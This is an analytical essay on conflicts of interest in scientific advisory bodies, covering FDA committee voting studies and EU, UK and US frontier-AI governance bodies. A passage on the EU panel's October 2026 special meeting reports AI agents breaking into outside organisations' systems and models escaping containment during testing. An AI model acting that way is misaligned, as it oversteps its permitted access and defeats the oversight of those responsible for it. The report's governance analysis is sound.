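*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) compared committee votes with FDA decisions for 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA acted against the committee's recommendation 22 per cent of the time. In three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee, for example by refusing a drug that the members had supported. It disagreed more often when the committee was divided. Of the 376 meetings, 271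 were about approving a new product and 27 were about safety action on an existing one, according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found closer agreement, with 88 per cent of decisions matching the votes. They studied 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 on human medicines only, while Zhang and colleagues also included medical devices. They also found that the FDA convened its committees less often over time.

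Neither percentage measures the committees' influence, because the FDA's staff and the members look at the same trials and would often agree even if the staff ignored the vote. The disagreements are more informative. They show that full-time officials overruled outside experts fairly regularly, mostly by being more cautious. If officials had been correcting for members' financial ties, we would expect more disagreement where more members had conflicts, but Zhang and colleagues found no such association. Either the conflicts seldom changed a recommendation or the officials did not correct for them.

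### Do members with financial ties vote differently?

An FDA committee meeting in 2005 suggested that members' financial ties can affect their votes. The committee was considering the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from at least one of the manufacturers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. If the members with ties had not voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Two months later, the FDA went against the committee on one of them, Bextra, and asked its manufacturer to withdraw it.

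This meeting may not be typical, since it became well known for its striking result. Lurie and colleagues studied transcripts of all 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73 per cent of them. Counting each person once for every meeting attended, 28 per cent had a conflict. Members withdrew because of a conflict only about 1 per cent of the time.

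Only 76 meetings had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, and Lurie and colleagues analysed these in six ways. In two of the analyses, they compared whole meetings and found no relationship between the share of members with conflicts and the result. In another, they recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts. This made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but the winning side did not change at any of them.

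The figure of 31 is less worrying than it looks, because removing members with conflicts can shrink the margin even when they voted like everyone else. If a committee votes ten to nil for a drug and three members have conflicts, removing them leaves seven to nil, and many of the actual votes were unanimous.

A better test compares members of the same committee, who have heard the same evidence about the same drug. In this comparison, members with any conflict of interest were about 10 per cent more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without one. Those with ties to a competitor were 20 per cent more likely. Members with ties to the drug's own manufacturer, called the sponsor, were an estimated 26 per cent less likely to support it, but only 11 meetings were available and the range of error was too wide to conclude anything.

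Lurie and colleagues then ran a simulation 100,000 times, giving each member with a tie the same chance of voting yes as the members of that committee without ties. From this they expected about 29.5 votes in favour from members with ties to competitors. Those members actually cast 36, slightly more than chance would easily explain.

The result for competitors is odd, because a person with shares in one company has no obvious financial reason to help its rival. Lurie and colleagues suggested that any tie to the industry might reflect a favourable attitude towards it. They also thought the FDA might already have removed the people with the most serious ties to the sponsor. Both explanations are plausible. If the first is right, part of the effect comes from the members' opinions and would remain if they gave up their financial ties.

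*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. This made it possible to separate members who had ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. Members with ties only to the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favor than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49). For members with ties to both, the odds ratio was 1.16, a difference that could not be distinguished from chance.

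If 60 per cent of members without ties vote for a drug, their odds of voting for it are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Members tied only to the sponsor had an odds ratio of 1.49, so their odds would be 1.5 times 1.49, or about 2.2, which means about 69 per cent of them would vote for the drug. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had an odds ratio of 4.97, so about 88 per cent of them would vote for it.

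Members who owned shares in the sponsor or were paid to speak for it were also more likely to vote in its favour, provided that they had no such tie to a competitor, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, The Milbank Quarterly's press release about the study. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "Not all ties are alike", and warned that simply counting them would mean losing some good advisers along with the bad.

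This is the best evidence available, but it doesn't establish that money changed anybody's vote. A company tends to invite doctors who already think well of its drug to join its advisory board, and they would probably have voted for the drug anyway. Many of the votes also came from the same people answering several questions at one meeting, so they provide less information than the same number of independent votes would. The figure for advisory boards is one of several that she calculated for different kinds of tie, so its exact size is somewhat uncertain.

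Ties to a sponsor affect a committee's decisions less than they affect individual members' votes. The typical meeting in the study by Lurie and colleagues had nine members and four voting consultants. If an exclusive tie to the sponsor raised one person's chance of voting favourably from 60 to 69 per cent, the expected number of favourable votes among the 13 would rise by less than a tenth of a vote. This fits a later paper, which Gaffney (2015) reported in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*. But the calculation assumes that the other voters are unaffected and that conflicts are spread across meetings rather than concentrated in a few. At the COX-2 meeting, ties were common and the votes were close, so the members with ties decided the outcome.

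Both studies also leave out employment, the tie that matters most for bodies on which company staff might sit. Lurie and colleagues excluded industry employees and non-voting industry members, and section 208 normally keeps a company's employees from voting on its own product. The evidence therefore comes mostly from consultants, speakers and shareholders. A salary probably has at least as much effect as a speaking fee, but nobody has measured its effect on these committees.

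### The FDA's policy of 2025

Congress and the FDA have tightened and loosened the rules several times, including through a 2012 law that relaxed them. In April 2025 the FDA's new commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that employees of companies the agency regulates would no longer serve as official members of its advisory committees unless the law required their membership. They could still attend and speak like other members of the public. He said the change would help restore trust in the agency, and that patients and their carers should have a larger role in meetings.

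The policy mainly affected industry representatives, who sat on the committees without a vote. It did not address the problem Pham-Kanter had found among voting academics who received fees or held shares. It could still be worthwhile, because a company employee can persuade others during the discussion, but the FDA had no comparable evidence about how often that happened. The policy also could not apply everywhere, since federal law requires a non-voting industry representative on each of the agency's medical device panels.

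Months later, in July 2025, the FDA held expert panels on hormone treatment for the menopause and on antidepressants in pregnancy. It picked the speakers and took no votes. It did not run the panels as advisory committees, so the requirements for balance and disclosure did not apply in the usual way. The professional body for American obstetricians complained that the antidepressants panel was badly unbalanced. Removing company employees from committees gives little protection against one-sided advice if officials can consult a panel whose opinions they already know instead.

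### Patrick Vallance's shares

Full-time officials can have conflicts too. Sir Patrick Vallance had run research at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) before he became government chief scientific adviser in 2018. In September 2020 *The Daily Telegraph* reported that he still had GSK shares worth about £600,000, from a deferred bonus due the following spring. GSK was developing a Covid vaccine with the French company Sanofi, and in July the government had agreed to buy up to 60 million doses. Vallance was chairing an expert group that advised the government on vaccines.

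The government said it had taken appropriate steps to manage his interests when it appointed him, and that he had no part in commercial decisions about buying vaccines. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, said he had not known about the shares until he read about them in the newspapers.

Nobody showed that the shares affected Vallance's advice, and there are reasons to doubt it. A change of 1 per cent in GSK's share price would have been worth about £6,000 to him, and a single vaccine was unlikely to move the price of such a large company much. The Sanofi vaccine was also delayed and missed the first vaccination campaign. But he still had a conflict of interest, since the shares could have influenced his judgement about which vaccines looked promising.

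Separating Vallance from the contracts only partly solved the problem. Officials who decide which vaccine to buy rely on scientists' judgment of which are likely to work, so an adviser can affect a purchase without seeing the contract. If Hancock did not know about the shares, he could not have allowed for them when he heard Vallance's advice. In the United States, section 208 would have barred a full-time adviser with such a holding from taking part in decisions about GSK's vaccine unless he sold the shares or obtained a waiver.

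Vallance's conflict came from his previous job, so a government salary did not remove it. His experience in that job made him unusually well qualified to advise on developing vaccines quickly. Officials can also have a conflict over jobs they might take after leaving government. Section 208 covers talks with a prospective employer, but not an official's private hope that a company will one day make an offer.

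### Five remedies

Disclosure is the least disruptive option, because the government keeps every member's expertise. In January 2002 the FDA drafted new disclosure rules for meetings about specific products. Lurie and colleagues found that members then gave the type and value of nearly all their ties and made clear whether these were with the sponsor or a competitor. The rules had little effect on how many members had ties or how often they withdrew. Members did not have to name the competitor, and the proportion of ties for which its name appeared in the transcript fell from 54 per cent to 1 per cent. Disclosure also doesn't remove the interest, so the official who receives the advice has to guess how much to discount it. An official who reads that eight members supported a drug, and that two of them consult for its manufacturer, can't tell whether either would have voted no without that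 tie.

Recusal keeps the member out of the affected decision but allows him or her to help with others. But the committee may lose the person it needs most. In 2005 an FDA committee considered whether muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, harmed the heart. No cardiologist attended the meeting, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict of interest. The committee supported the drug, and the developers dropped it the next year, after an outside analysis found more deaths, heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it. A cardiologist might have seen the danger.

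Recusal does not always stop a member from speaking, either. Lurie and colleagues describe a member who withdrew because he had invented a competing product, then gave a presentation in the public part of the same meeting. He disclosed his interest, but his colleagues still knew him and would presumably work with him again at the next meeting.

A non-voting seat lets a member contribute knowledge without directly affecting the vote. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of an industry representative on an eye-device panel who works for one lens maker, owns its stock and is allowed to discuss a competitor's lens. A consumer representative with $30,000 of stock in the company under review would need a waiver to take part in such a discussion. The industry representative's position is more open, because everybody knows whose interests she represents. But an expert can influence a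 discussion far more by raising a convincing objection than by casting one vote out of 13, and studies that count votes cannot detect this influence.

Divestment, or selling the shares, removes that tie but not those created by a salary, a grant or friendships. Someone who, like Vallance, has not yet received the shares may be unable to sell them but could give them up. Divestment can also be expensive. In the United States, a regular official who has to sell may postpone the capital gains tax, but a special government employee cannot. A scientist is unlikely to sell a large holding and pay the tax at once in order to serve for five days a year.

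The surest way to keep a company's employees from advising on its affairs is to exclude them, but a committee can do this only if enough qualified people remain. Lurie and colleagues thought the FDA could manage with far fewer conflicts, because seven of its 16 drug committees already kept the proportion of people with ties to 20 per cent or less. They particularly wanted to remove members with large interests. Medicine has the advantage that many people at hospitals and universities study drugs without working for the companies that make them.

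Even a strict ban on employees misses indirect ties. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 times that a drug's sponsor had paid for a member of the public to fly to a meeting and speak, and at least 32 times that a group that appeared to represent patients had money from an affected company. Matthew Abola and Prasad found that 31 of the 103 public speakers they could identify at cancer drug meetings from 2009 to 2014 had reported ties to the company seeking approval. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) argue that the FDA has given less attention to the patient and consumer representatives on its committees, who may be active in organisations that drug companies fund. If an agency replaces company employees with patients, as Makary proposed, it needs to check who funds the patients' organisations.

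Excluding people with financial ties also does not address the opinions of those who remain, and a panel can still be one-sided if the officials who choose it want a particular answer. The European Union nevertheless bars AI developers' employees from the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI law.

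## Frontier AI in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union can keep developers' employees off its scientific panel partly because full-time officials do most of the technical work and the panel only advises them. The United Kingdom also relies on a permanent office, and has hired some of the developers' former researchers to work there as civil servants.

### The AI Office

The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop these models and offer them in Europe. Its heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a class meant to include frontier models. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, the law presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission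 can add other models. Providers of models in this class must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model and require the provider to deal with a risk. In June 2026, 40 of its staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The figure came in reply to a question about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, after news about Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model.

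Forty officials who each work about 220 days a year provide 8,800 days of work. If each of the panel's 60 members gave five days a year, as many members of the British colleges of experts do, the panel would provide 300 days. Even a small office therefore has far more time than a large panel, and only the office can follow a provider from week to week.

The Office has been slow to fill its senior posts, though. It had no head of AI safety from its creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when the job went to Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still facing criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

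### Sixty experts

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the scientific panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. Candidates had until September 2025 to apply. They needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and proven expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as evaluating models, offensive hacking or measuring the computing power used in training. On 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began, the European Commission appointed 60 candidates, the maximum the regulation allows.

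The regulation also requires at least four-fifths of the members to come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of these countries should have at least one member if it has a suitable applicant, and none may have more than three. Zenner, who had worked on the act in the European Parliament, argued in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the Commission should choose members for their expertise and give way to member states only when justified. The Commission's list of members includes someone from every EU country and 11 people from outside the area, one fewer than the limit. Among the 11 are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work at OpenAI. The nationality rules do less harm in a panel of 60 than they would in a committee of 12, because half the places are still open after every country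 has one member.

Members serve for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. It can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality and, under the call for applications, one who can no longer contribute effectively. Disagreeing with the Commission in public is not a listed ground for dismissal, so members have somewhat better protection than David Nutt had on the British drugs council. The Commission could still decline to renew the appointment of a member it disliked.

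Panel members don't receive a salary. The Commission pays them for leading a task, as rapporteur, or contributing to one, but only when the AI Office has asked for the work. Members who investigate a danger on their own initiative can claim travel expenses but get no fee, which gives them a small incentive to leave the agenda to the Office.

Every member of the panel signs a declaration of confidentiality and must follow the EU's rules on classified information. Without these restrictions, developers would be unlikely to give the panel their test results. But the restrictions also prevent a member who reads something alarming from describing it to a newspaper or a parliament, even if the AI Office does nothing. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly run the secretariat, which publishes the panel's opinions but leaves out trade secrets and anything that would harm the EU's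 strategic interests.

### Evaluators and the exclusion rule

Under the regulation, a member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider during the term. The rule covers providers of any AI system, so it excludes employees of many companies besides frontier developers.

The rules clearly exclude a provider's employees, but it is unclear which contracts with a provider they exclude. The regulation refers to a relationship that could affect the member's independence. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) left out that qualification and ruled out any contract with a provider. Taken literally, this would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, probably including most applicants. The Commission must therefore be judging which contracts could affect independence.

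People who work for evaluators are the hardest case. Outside evaluators usually need an agreement with the developer to test an unreleased model, and some charge for the work. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Another member, Adam Gleave, is chief executive of the research organisation FAR AI.

Neither of these organisations is a frontier developer, so working for one doesn't break the ban on employees. It is less clear whether an evaluator's agreement with a developer counts as a contract of the panel member who works for the evaluator. Read literally, the rule covers only the expert, and the evaluator is a separate legal entity, so the agreement doesn't count. An evaluator's director could then sit on the panel even if one developer provided half the evaluator's income. A stricter reading would treat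 the agreement as the director's own contract, but it would exclude many of the people outside companies and governments who have tested an unreleased frontier model.

A member might also have personally signed a confidentiality agreement with a developer. Such an agreement is a contract, but it may involve no money and only stop the member from revealing what he or she saw. Whether it threatens the member's independence depends on its terms. An agreement that lets the developer approve what the member publishes is much more worrying than one that protects a password.

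The declaration of interests covers much of what the exclusion rule misses. Candidates must list jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts from the past five years with any organisation that has an interest in the panel's field. They must also declare research support, including non-monetary support, even if it went to their institution. Free access to a model for research would probably count. A candidate who works for an evaluator that received a developer's grant would therefore have to declare it, even without a personal contract with the developer.

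Candidates must declare shares in any one company if they are worth more than €10,000 or carry at least 5 per cent of the votes. The exclusion rule does not cover shares, so a former employee of a developer could join the panel and keep shares in that developer if the Commission agreed.

A declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. If the Commission finds a conflict, it can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as staying out of certain meetings, drafts or votes. Recusal suits evaluators fairly well, because someone whose organisation tested a model could stay out of the panel's work on that model but still help with the method for measuring computing power.

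The Commission publishes the members' declarations, so outsiders can look for ties that it has missed or tolerated. But the form has fields only for the organisation, the dates and a description of the activity, not for the amount of money. A reader can learn that a developer supported an evaluator, but not whether the money paid for one workshop or most of the staff. The American medicines committees disclosed more after 2002, when members gave the value of nearly all their ties.

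Evaluators also have an interest in how much testing is done by outside organisations. The panel's job includes helping to develop the methods the Office will use to test models, and if it recommends more outside testing, evaluators will get more work, whichever developers they have contracts with. Recusal from decisions about one company does not deal with this conflict, just as it does not for the vaccine maker's chemist who helps to write a standard for the whole industry.

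The exclusion rule is therefore strict about a developer's employees but may be lenient towards people whose organisation depends on developers. Some of that leniency is reasonable, because an evaluator can survive losing one client and its reputation depends on finding problems. But there are only a few frontier developers, and an evaluator that loses access to two of them may have little left to test.

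Members also bring strong opinions. Gleave and the panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, who runs the think tank The Future Society, spoke at a conference during the UN General Assembly's High-Level Week in September 2026, according to El Cronista's *UN*. The conference called for inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms for AI. The declaration form has a question about opinions that candidates have defended in the panel's field. The panel has 60 members, most of them academics, which leaves room for people who disagree with Moës and Gleave. It is harder to judge whether the Commission chose enough people who do.

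### The lead scientific adviser

The AI Office also has its own scientific adviser. Euronews (2025) reported that the Office advertised for someone to lead the scientific approach to general-purpose AI across all its work, particularly model testing. The post was still vacant in December 2025. It has since gone to Alessandro Abate, who studies how to prove that systems with partly random behaviour will act as intended, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

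The university still describes Abate as a professor in its computer science department, so he may be combining the two jobs, as Ian Young does at the Food Standards Agency. The European Commission's organisation chart for the AI Office shows his post alongside the six units, not inside the safety unit, which should make it easier for him to question that unit's work.

Abate is also on the Commission's list of panel members dated 5 November 2026, though the list may be out of date. If it is correct, he belongs to a panel that advises the Office he works for and can warn it of dangers it has missed. The British code would normally keep an official off such a committee. The European rule only requires members to be independent of providers, and the regulation doesn't mention the adviser's post.

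If Abate held both positions, he could tell the panel which decisions were coming and explain its opinions to the officials who had to use them, much as James Killian did in the White House. But he would be in an awkward position if the panel had to vote on whether his own colleagues had overlooked something.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning under Article 90 of the AI Act. Members can start preparing an alert without being asked, for example if one of them suspects that a new model can break into hospital networks with little human help. They need reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk.

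Next they gather evidence. If three members want a hearing with outside witnesses, the chair can ask the secretariat to arrange one and publish its conclusions. To get a developer's unpublished documents, a rapporteur needs the support of at least a third of the panel (20 members) and must show that the work is impossible without the documents. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission can require the developer to supply the documents, but only the rapporteur and the contributors may read them.

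Officials appoint rapporteurs, so members acting on their own may not have one who can make this request. The panel was meant to be able to warn the Office about anything it had missed, but the panel may need the Office's help to learn enough to do so.

Issuing the alert requires votes from a majority of all members, at least 31 of the 60, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The high threshold protects developers from a few members with a grievance. But if the case depends on confidential documents, most of the 31 will have to trust the two or three colleagues who have read them.

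The alert must identify the provider and set out the facts and the reasons for concern. The panel sends it through a secure system, and the Office has two weeks to deal with it. If the Office asks for more information, the two weeks do not start until the information arrives. The Office could therefore take well over two weeks to answer an alert about a model already in use.

If the Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. It can then demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or require the developer to reduce the risk. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise the Office. The Commission can also use the alert as a reason to classify the model as one with systemic risk.

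If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation requires it to give reasons for refusing to request documents but not for closing an alert, even though closing an alert is the more serious decision. The British home secretary, by contrast, must explain in writing any rejection of a key recommendation from the drugs council.

### The special meeting of October 2026

The panel's first urgent business came from incidents in the summer of 2026, when agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. It discussed losses of control over models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

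As a result of the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every instance in which a model had broken containment, including those the press had not reported, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. The Commission's account does not separate the panel's questions from the Office's own, so it is hard to tell how much difference the panel made.

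Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the investigation had also raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The panel's engineers can explain how an agent got out, but the Commission's lawyers will have to decide whether the act applies to a model the company was still testing.

The Commission's account of the panel's work up to its meeting on 23 November mentions no qualified alert. Alerts are meant for dangers that the Office has not noticed or does not want to pursue. The Office was already investigating in October, so an alert would have added little, and that month's meeting did not test how well alerts work. When the panel first met in person, in November, members were still deciding the scope of their initial work on subjects such as cyber attacks, manipulation and biological weapons.

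### Industry in the Advisory Forum

Industry is represented in a separate body, the Advisory Forum, which Article 67 of the AI Act established. The Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants, according to the European Commission's description of the forum. They come from companies, universities and civil society, and serve for two years. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do three standards bodies.

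The forum covers the whole act, including technical standards and the practical problems of compliance. It can give the Commission opinions and recommendations, but only the scientific panel can issue qualified alerts. A company can therefore use the forum to explain why a proposed rule would be expensive, without voting on whether a model is dangerous.

In November 2026 the members elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Catarina Nunes Santos, an executive at the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, represents the commercial members. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, represents the non-commercial members. The co-chairs are close to what American law calls representative members, since everyone knows whose views each is there to present.

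In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, ECNL objects that only 36 of the forum's 174 members represent registered non-profit organisations. ECNL is a non-profit group and so has an interest in the number, but its concern is reasonable because a large bloc of companies could dominate a vote. The other 138 members don't all represent companies, though, since some are academics.

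The panel's leaders spoke at the forum's November meeting about how the two bodies could work together. Some contact is useful, because the panel's members need to know how developers build and test models, and developers' staff often know this best. Under the regulation, the panel can also learn this from witnesses at a hearing, who answer questions and leave before the members discuss their advice.

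### From the AI Council to the AI Security Institute

The UK began with a part-time committee, the AI Council, which the government formed in 2019 with members from universities and companies. One member was Chris Bishop, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge. The council advised on matters such as skills, data and the use of AI in business. In January 2021 it called for a national AI strategy, which the government published that September. Microsoft had an interest in the strategy, as did thousands of other companies, and nobody asked Bishop to judge whether a Microsoft model was safe.

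By 2023 ministers wanted to know what the newest models could do, and a committee that met a few times a year could not test them. The government set up a taskforce with £100 million and the freedom to hire technical staff, and the AI Council stopped meeting the same year. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had put money into AI companies, including Anthropic. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building the models the taskforce would study, which was practical because he was taking on a major public role.

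The taskforce also had an external advisory board, which included Bengio and Paul Christiano. Christiano, an American researcher, had led work on AI alignment at OpenAI before founding a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. The centre's evaluation team was one of the taskforce's partners, so Christiano was advising a public body that worked with his own organisation, an instance of the evaluator problem three years before the EU panel.

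Alongside its external members, the board included the director of GCHQ (the British signals intelligence agency) and the deputy national security adviser. Officials like these could tell the taskforce which dangers worried the government and help it get secret information, but they were less well placed to tell the government that it was asking the wrong questions.

In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, and said the board would continue to advise it. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. The AI Taskforce that Lord Vallance now chairs is a different body from the 2023 taskforce.

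### Hiring from the developers

The institute learns much of what it knows about developers from employees who used to work for them. Its early senior recruits included Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. Such people know how a developer prepares a model for release and where the developer's tests are likely to be weak. As full-time officials they can use that knowledge all week, whereas a committee member might get one afternoon to comment on a paper.

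A researcher at OpenAI would have to leave the company to join either the EU's panel or the British institute's permanent staff. The institute would get far more of the researcher's time than the panel would, but it would have to pay a full salary, and developers can usually offer much more. The researcher's knowledge of the company would also start to go out of date after he or she left. The field changes every few months, so the institute needs to keep recruiting, and some of its staff will go back to industry.

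General civil service rules apply to these recruits. They must declare shares and other business interests that they could advance through their official position, and the department can tell them to sell. They must not take part in decisions that could affect the value of their investments. But a former employee of a privately owned developer may be unable to sell their shares in it quickly, and until they do, the safest course is to keep them away from tests of the company's models. Because there are only a few frontier developers, this could exclude a specialist from much of the institute's work.

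The rules deal less with loyalty to former colleagues or hopes of a future job. Officials may need permission to take a new post for up to two years after they leave, depending on their seniority, and the government can attach conditions. This requirement makes it harder to sell inside knowledge to a developer straight away, but it can't show whether an official went easy on a company while in government in the hope of working there.

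A secondment raises a more direct problem, because a seconded researcher is still employed elsewhere and expects to return. This may do little harm if the employer is a university. But if a developer lent a researcher to help test its own models, the secondment would recreate the conflict of interest that permanent employment is supposed to remove. The researcher could safely explain how the model works if someone else interpreted the test results.

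Like private evaluators, the institute needs developers' agreement to test unreleased models, and no British law requires developers to provide them. Its staff have secure salaries, but they cannot do their work if a company that dislikes their findings stops cooperating. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to demand access to models, but it has fewer well-known frontier researchers on its staff to use that access.

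## Frontier AI in the United States and at the United Nations

No federal law in the United States requires developers to hand over unreleased models for testing, and the country spends about an eighth as much on its public evaluator as Britain does on its own. But American presidents have appointed the heads of technology companies to their advisory committees. The United Nations also lets company employees sit on its scientific panel on AI.

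### The Homeland Security board of 2024

The Department of Homeland Security created its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024, under an order from President Biden. Its 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. The other members included the heads of an airline and an oil company, civil rights leaders, public officials and academics.

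The board advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies, but did not judge whether any company's model was safe. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, drawn up with the board, on what developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators should each do. The developers' chief executives therefore helped write their own companies' duties, much like the vaccine company's chemist in the American ethics rules, though these duties were unenforceable.

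The Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees in January 2025, so the board lasted about nine months. Like the British AI Council, it had no statute to protect it.

### The president's council of 2026

President Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology that same month, in an order published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), but took 14 months to appoint anyone to it. In February 2026 Representative Valerie Foushee and other members of Congress complained that they could find no recent public record of the council's progress or membership.

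On 25 March the president appointed 13 people to his council of advisors (The White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, 2026). Two have close ties to frontier AI developers. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Sergey Brin co-founded Google. Five others come from companies that supply the industry. Jensen Huang is from Nvidia and Lisa Su is from AMD, which both make chips. Michael Dell's company makes computers, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz are at Oracle, which rents out computing power. Marc Andreessen and David Friedberg are technology investors, Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear energy companies, and Fred Ehrsam co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The only university scientist is John Martinis, a physicist who shared a Nobel prize in 2025.

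The suppliers also have a stake in AI policy. A rule that made developers train fewer large models would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips and Oracle's data centres. A ban that covered only developers' employees would therefore miss much of the council's financial interest. The EU's exclusion rule covers providers of any AI system and would probably keep out about half of the 13.

The president also left out some important companies. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) reports the notable absence of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and anyone from Microsoft. Nobody from Anthropic is on the list either. Members could therefore have an interest in rules that burden their rivals more than their own companies, and those rivals would not be on the council to object.

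The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House promised more members "in the near future". As of late October, the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) still described the appointment of the first members. The co-chairs are David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, the full-time director of the White House science office.

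### Arguments about its membership

Earlier councils had many more academics. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served on the council were university scientists, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). Under Biden, 19 of 28 were, not counting the chairs, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*.

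The industry members have changed as well. In Trump's first term, two of the seven were chief executives and the other five were heads of research or chief technology officers. The president has since chosen chief executives, who usually know less about their company's experiments than a head of research does and own more of the company.

There is still a case for appointing executives, who know what their companies plan to build and can change those plans, which a professor cannot. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard also have scientific training, each with a doctorate from MIT. Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, called Su and Martinis outstanding in both science and technology. Kratsios said the council "unites America's brightest minds". Kenny Evans, the Rice University scholar, was less enthusiastic but not surprised. He thinks a council's membership has always reflected the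 president's priorities, which in this case are AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said that nearly every member of the council has a direct financial stake in the policies it will advise on, R&D World reported. Google, Meta and Nvidia had each given $1 million to the president's inauguration. Google was also defending itself against the federal government in several competition cases. None of this proves that a member will give slanted advice, but a company affected by so many government decisions has several reasons to keep the president happy.

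Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained instead that the council has no biologist. In March this looked like a general worry about American biotechnology, but it became more pressing in October, when the government asked the council to study the risks of AI, including biosecurity.

### Members' legal position

Council members serve without pay but can claim travel expenses, under the order reproduced in the White House's *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*.

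Unpaid advisers can still be special government employees, as members of earlier councils were. If the present members have that status, section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, applies to them. The exemption for matters that affect a whole class of companies would cover Zuckerberg's job at Meta but not his shares, which make up nearly all of his interest in the company. The same is true of Huang, Ellison and Dell. All four would need individual waivers to advise on a safety standard for frontier models.

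Council members would not need waivers for a subject too broad to count as a particular matter. The White House said in March that the council would focus on what new technologies mean for American workers, which is probably broad enough. A study of how to control a few companies' models is more likely to count as a particular matter. When the White House named the 13 members, it did not explain how it would handle their interests or say whether any of them had a waiver.

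### A report on risks

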